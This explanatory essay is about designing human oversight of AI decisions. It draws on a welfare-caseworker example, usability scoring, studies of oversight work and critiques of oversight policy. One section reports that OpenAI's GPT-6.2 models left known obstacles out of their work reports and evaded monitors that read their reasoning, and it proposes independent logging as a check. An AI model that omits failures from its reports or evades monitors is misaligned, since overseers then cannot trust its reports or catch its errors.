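Repeating a full test after every update would be too expensive for a model that changes each month. A company could first run the old and new versions on the same set of cases, which needs no overseers. If the new version makes the same kinds of error at about the same rate, the earlier result probably still applies for now. If it makes different errors, makes far fewer, or explains its wrong answers more persuasively, the company should repeat the planted-error test with a small group. If the alerts or controls change, the company should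 revalidate the tasks affected. It should also repeat the test from time to time even without an update, because overseers' habits change.

### The System Usability Scale

Many teams test an interface with the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed in 1986. It takes a couple of minutes and works for almost any product. After using the system, people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are negative, for example that it was needlessly complex.

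To calculate the score, testers subtract 1 from each rating of a positive statement and subtract each rating of a negative statement from 5. They add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. If a caseworker gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2, each rating contributes 3 points, for a total of 30 and a score of 75. Scores range from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages. The average across many products is around 68.

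The SUS measures how usable people feel a system is. None of its statements covers whether the user's decisions were right, and people can't report errors they never noticed. The programmers in the coding experiment described earlier who confidently left hidden defects in place could sincerely have given the tool a high score.

One of the ten statements is about feeling confident while using the system. An interface that makes people overconfident would therefore score higher on it. The green ticks that appeared next to requirements a web agent had failed to meet might have had this effect. A screen that interrupts people, shows them conflicting evidence and makes them think could well score lower yet help them catch more errors.

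Suppose caseworkers try two screens for the benefits model. With the first, which scores 82 on the SUS, they catch three of ten planted errors. With the second, which scores 64, they catch seven. The second is better for oversight, but its low score is a reason to find out what annoys people, since they may look for ways around a screen they dislike. The SUS is a reasonable way to choose between the screens only if their catch rates and false alarms are about the same.

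## What good interface design cannot supply

Oversight usually needs a usable interface, but whether a usable interface is enough depends partly on what "usable" means. ISO defines usability by results, so an interface is usable if overseers correct nearly all of a system's errors with it. Such an interface is trivially enough for oversight, because the specification already includes trained staff, a manageable caseload and the power to change a decision. In everyday speech, a usable interface is just one with a clear screen and working controls. That is not enough, because an office can have such an interface and still lack the other conditions.

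### What else an overseer needs

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise four conditions for effective oversight from an earlier analysis, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An effective overseer can change what happens (causal power) and knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it (epistemic access). They are also in control of their own conduct, for example not exhausted (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Gaube and colleagues, in their framework from the 2025 seminar, add that overseers need permission to act, and they include time among the things an organisation has to provide.

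This table applies these conditions to a caseworker who checks an AI model's advice on benefits.

| Condition | What the interface can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The records behind the advice | Training in benefits law |
| Causal power | An "Override" button | A payment system that accepts the change |
| Attention | Doubtful cases at the top of the list | Shifts short enough to stay alert |
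| Motivation | News of what earlier corrections achieved | A manager who values corrections as well as speed |
| Authority | A control that the caseworker's login can use | A rule that nobody may punish its use |
| Time | Information that is quick to read | A smaller caseload |

Causal power and authority are easy to confuse because a button can appear to work when either is missing. A caseworker may be authorized to make corrections but lack causal power because they never reach the payment system. Another caseworker with an identical screen may be able to make corrections that go through, but lack the authority to do so because a manager has forbidden corrections without a meeting.

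An organisation can also undermine motivation without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment faced a similar problem, since correcting for discrimination could cost them money.

People who leave a task to an AI system get less practice at it, so using the system can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma. To keep caseworkers in practice, a welfare office could have them decide some applications without the model, but this would use up part of the time the model was supposed to save.

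### Good oversight work

Motivation and attention depend on what the job is like. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues therefore use the SMART model from research on work design. Under this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Mastery includes understanding what the job is and how well one is doing it.

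To find out what overseers want, the researchers held workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience marking students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and some said the task had left them frustrated, bored or feeling useless.

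The participants' old job of marking had shaped how they understood their new job of overseeing the AI. One participant knew that the task was oversight, but slipped back into marking because the answers were laid out like an exam. An interface can help by sorting the answers, as the groups' designs did, so that overseers can concentrate on unusual answers or on students who narrowly failed.

What people find meaningful can also affect which errors they look for. One participant searched for marks the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another tried to save students from failing because of an AI error, and enjoyed the task more. But someone who takes the second approach will miss marks that are too high. An organisation that needs both kinds of error corrected can't let overseers choose whichever goal they find most satisfying.

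The workshops produced paper prototypes and 12 points for designers to consider, such as whether overseers can see the effect of their interventions. The researchers did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Cedric Faas and a partly different team then studied a real oversight job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. A university statistics course gave its 159 students an AI assistant to discuss exercises with. The course's eight tutors each had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved, in addition to teaching and marking. The researchers observed the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

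After six weeks the tutors described the work as tedious, and most of them didn't know whether their comments had any effect. By the time a tutor read a conversation, the student had already had the assistant's answer, so the comments could help only later students, and only by changing the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before allowing that, so they changed nothing for the first two months.

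In week nine the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | They valued the control and found the work more stimulating, though still repetitive |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to see | One described "a sense of community", and several valued the contact |
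| Feedback Inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | They valued it but wanted it more often |
| Save-For-Later | Stored conversations for another time | They discussed it little, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Some could intervene more precisely, but students could not reply |
| AI Behaviour Change | Revised the assistant's instructions, using themes from the tutors' comments | They wanted the assistant to keep changing in response to their comments |

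The last change gave the tutors causal power but was hardly an interface change. The researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions so that it would keep explanations short and give away less in its hints, as the tutors had asked.

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the other gave the same rating. But at the second workshop, in week 12, all eight were still concerned about impact. One said that their comments did not continuously lead to "actual improvements in the responses" of the assistant.

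The interface probably became easier to use. The tutors filled in the System Usability Scale before and after the changes, and the study's appendix plots their answers but gives no overall score. It describes a tendency towards better usability, with divided opinions on whether the interface was inconsistent or cumbersome and on how confident people felt using it. Usability could improve while doubt continued, because none of the scale's statements is about whether the user's work has any effect.

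The researchers conclude that the tutors lacked a sense of impact because of the oversight arrangement, not the interface. This seems right. Designers could probably have made the tutors feel better during the first two months with a message such as "Thank you, your feedback improves the assistant", but the message would have been false.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Several asked for shared guidance, partly out of fairness. For now, whichever tutor opens a conversation decides how much help the assistant should give. An interface could show tutors where their judgements differ, but somebody responsible for the course has to set the standard.

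The researchers acknowledge that eight people are too few for firm conclusions. All were advanced students in computing-related fields at one university, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. They received all six changes at once and there was no comparison group, so the higher mastery ratings could have come from any of the changes or from something else. Some ratings also moved in unexpected directions. Although the tutors praised Peer Sharing, all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before. The researchers suggest that the feature made tutors notice how little contact the task offered.

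The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found, and they could not have found most of them. Eight tutors reviewing five conversations a week would cover 480 in 12 weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so if each was a separate conversation, the tutors read about a fifth of them. The study is good evidence that people can doubt the value of their oversight even when the interface improves, but much weaker evidence of how well the tutors oversaw the assistant.

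### Green's objection: oversight can legitimise a flawed system

Ben Green doubts that policies can count on supplying the missing conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that, according to the vast majority of the evidence, people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that when policymakers assume people can, they create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and themselves less accountable for the harm that follows.

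Suppose caseworkers without AI decide 40 of every 1,000 applications wrongly. A vendor offers a model that gets 80 of 1,000 wrong, which the office would normally reject. But a caseworker will review every recommendation, and the office assumes that this will catch 70% of the errors, leaving only 24, so it buys the model. In practice the caseworkers catch 20%, leaving 64 wrong decisions even if they never overturn a correct recommendation.

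The caseworkers in this example correct 16 errors, but applicants are still worse off than before, because the office bought a model it would have rejected without the promise of oversight. A study comparing the model with and without caseworkers would find that oversight helps and miss the harm Green describes.

Green's evidence dates from 2021, and some later experiments are more encouraging. For instance, the best approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested more than halved the share of unsafe actions that people let through. Green's first argument is too strong if it means that design makes no difference. But people using that prompt still let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, so his warning against assuming a high catch rate stands.

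### Elish's objection: the overseer takes the blame

Someone has to answer for the 64 wrong decisions, and the caseworker's name is on them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

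One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The automatic system had the water level, but no display in the control room showed it directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

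Newspapers blamed human error, and so in part did the presidential commission that investigated. Elish argues that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with clogged filters and cut corners on valve tests, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

A better display might well have prevented the operators' worst mistake, so the case partly supports investing in interfaces. But a better interface can also make it easier to blame the overseer. Suppose a caseworker's screen shows a clear warning that an income record is out of date, and the log shows that the caseworker opened the page before approving a wrongful refusal. The caseworker looks careless, but would look much less careless if the log also showed that this was the 58th case of the day and that the previous 40 warnings had been false.

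An office that records its overseers' decisions should also record the conditions in which they made them. When an error gets through, the office can then check whether the overseer had the knowledge, causal power, authority and time to prevent it. If so, it is fair to hold the overseer responsible. If not, responsibility lies mainly with whoever could have supplied what was missing.

### How supporters of oversight reply

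Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They write that oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats, and they cite Green and Elish. But they see these as risks to design against. On their account, oversight takes more than a person's presence. An organisation has to assign it, train people for it and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

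They also reject the picture of one person who has to catch everything, and propose at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system or the way people use it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts, for instance by requiring a hospital to have its model retrained.

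Systemic oversight would have helped the tutors, because someone would have had the job of turning their comments into changes to the assistant. It is also suited to detecting discrimination.

The framework includes a template for organisations to record who monitors what, who may intervene and how. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is useful to discover before launch, but finding a gap on paper doesn't show that the completed arrangement catches more errors.

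Extra layers, such as second reviewers, also help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. An auditor who relies on the same incomplete record as the caseworker may find almost nothing the caseworker missed.

Neither side believes that appointing an overseer is enough, and Gaube and colleagues say that meaningful oversight may sometimes be unachievable. The two sides still disagree about how often organisations will supply the conditions that oversight needs. Green has the stronger case on what to assume beforehand. An office that needs its overseers to catch half of a model's errors should have evidence that they can, because applicants are harmed if the office is wrong.

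### What the system leaves out of its reports

At Three Mile Island, the information the operators lacked existed but did not reach their displays. Overseers of AI agents face a further difficulty, because much of what they see on screen may come from the agent they are supposed to check.

When OpenAI released two new models in November 2026, it acknowledged a problem of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety documentation for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page headed "Blocker Deception". Its overview, as relayed by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" here means that the models had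 encountered the obstacles they left out, rather than failing to notice them.

Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to check an applicant's income against ten payslips. One file is missing, but the agent reports "Income checked" without mentioning this. Even if the designer makes the message large, clear and accessible, the caseworker will have no reason to doubt it. If 30% of an agent's failures don't appear on the screen, and the overseer has no other source of information, even a perfect overseer will catch at most 70% of the failures.

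Also showing the model's written reasoning may not close the gap. According to Mowshowitz, the system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A more reliable remedy is to collect some of the evidence without relying on the model. Ordinary software can record which files the agent opened and compare them with the list it was supposed to check. The screen would show "9 of 10 payslips opened" next to the agent's report. This would reveal that the agent skipped a payslip but not that it misread one, so the caseworker should still check some of the agent's figures against the payslips.

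OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions, and two tests can't show how often such omissions happen in daily work. But an organisation that relies on an agent's reports should include missing files and failed steps among its planted errors, and repeat the test when it changes models.

### When deliberate friction helps

Designers usually try to make every action quick. Deliberate friction makes an action slower or harder so that people think before they take it. One form is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice, although the evidence for this is mixed.

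Friction is most useful before an action that is rare, harmful if wrong and difficult to undo. For example, a caseworker might have to select the income record that justifies a refusal before sending it, which requires them to look at the evidence. An "Are you sure?" box requires only another click, and people who see it 200 times a day will soon click without reading, as they do with other approval prompts.

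Suppose selecting the record takes 30 seconds, one refusal in 100 is wrong, and the extra step raises the share of wrong refusals that caseworkers catch by 20 percentage points. They would then catch one more wrong refusal for every 500 they check, and the extra step would take a little over four hours in total. That is a reasonable use of time if the refusal would have left a family without money for a month. However, the 20 points are an assumption, so an office should test the step before making it permanent.

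The placement of friction matters as much as the amount. An office that demands a written reason only for corrections puts friction in the wrong place. A designer who wants people to correct errors should make accepting an output at least as demanding as correcting it. Stopping a system should have no added friction, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. Where stopping is dangerous, a controlled stop is better than a confirmation box.

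Two of the groups in Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' workshops went further and removed the option to accept or reject each mark, to discourage overseers from marking every exam again. Overseers could review the answers that seemed doubtful and then finish the whole task with one button.

An interface without an "Accept" button suits a reviewer who samples a system's work, but it would be dangerous where a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, because an answer that somebody checked and found correct looks the same as one that nobody opened. The interface should at least record which answers the overseer opened, so that nobody later mistakes an unopened answer for an approved one.

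### When to restrict a system or not use it

Some problems remain after the organisation has improved the interface, the training and the workload. Before relying on oversight, it can ask whether the system would be acceptable if the overseers caught nothing. If it would, oversight is an extra protection, and a modest catch rate is welcome. If it would not, the decision to use the system depends on the overseers, and the organisation can calculate how well they have to perform:

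required catch rate = 1 − (acceptable number of errors ÷ number of errors the system makes)

In the earlier example, the model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. Caseworkers make 40 without it, so the office should accept no more than 40 with it. Caseworkers must therefore catch at least half of the model's errors. If realistic tests show that they catch 20%, a clearer screen might help a little, but the catch rate would have to more than double. The true requirement is often higher, because the formula assumes that all errors do equal harm and that overseers never override sound advice.

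Restricting the model may work better. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applications are simple and 300 are complex, and the model gets 14 of the simple ones and 66 of the complex ones wrong. Caseworkers without AI get 4% of each kind wrong. If the office uses the model only for simple applications, its overseers will leave about 11 errors in those, and caseworkers will make about 12 in the complex ones. The total is 23 errors, compared with 64 if the office uses the model for every application and 40 if it doesn't use the model, even though the overseers are no better at catching errors.

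An office could also let the model recommend granting a benefit but never refusing one, and send the remaining applications to caseworkers without advice. The caseworkers would soon realise that missing advice means the model would have recommended refusal. To prevent this, the office would also have to withhold advice on some applications that the model would have recommended granting.

With some systems, people don't have enough time for oversight, and restricting the types of case the systems handle won't give them more. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. They suggest that such systems might need built-in limits before anyone uses them. These limits also need testing, but they don't depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment.

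Not using a system can also harm people. If applicants wait four months for a decision because the office is short of staff, a model with some uncorrected errors could leave them better off. That would be a good reason to use it, provided the office estimates errors from how many its caseworkers actually miss, tells applicants how to appeal, and does not present the caseworkers' signatures as proof that the decisions are right. If the model is acceptable only when the office assumes a catch rate that nobody has observed, the office should wait until it has tested how many errors its caseworkers catch.
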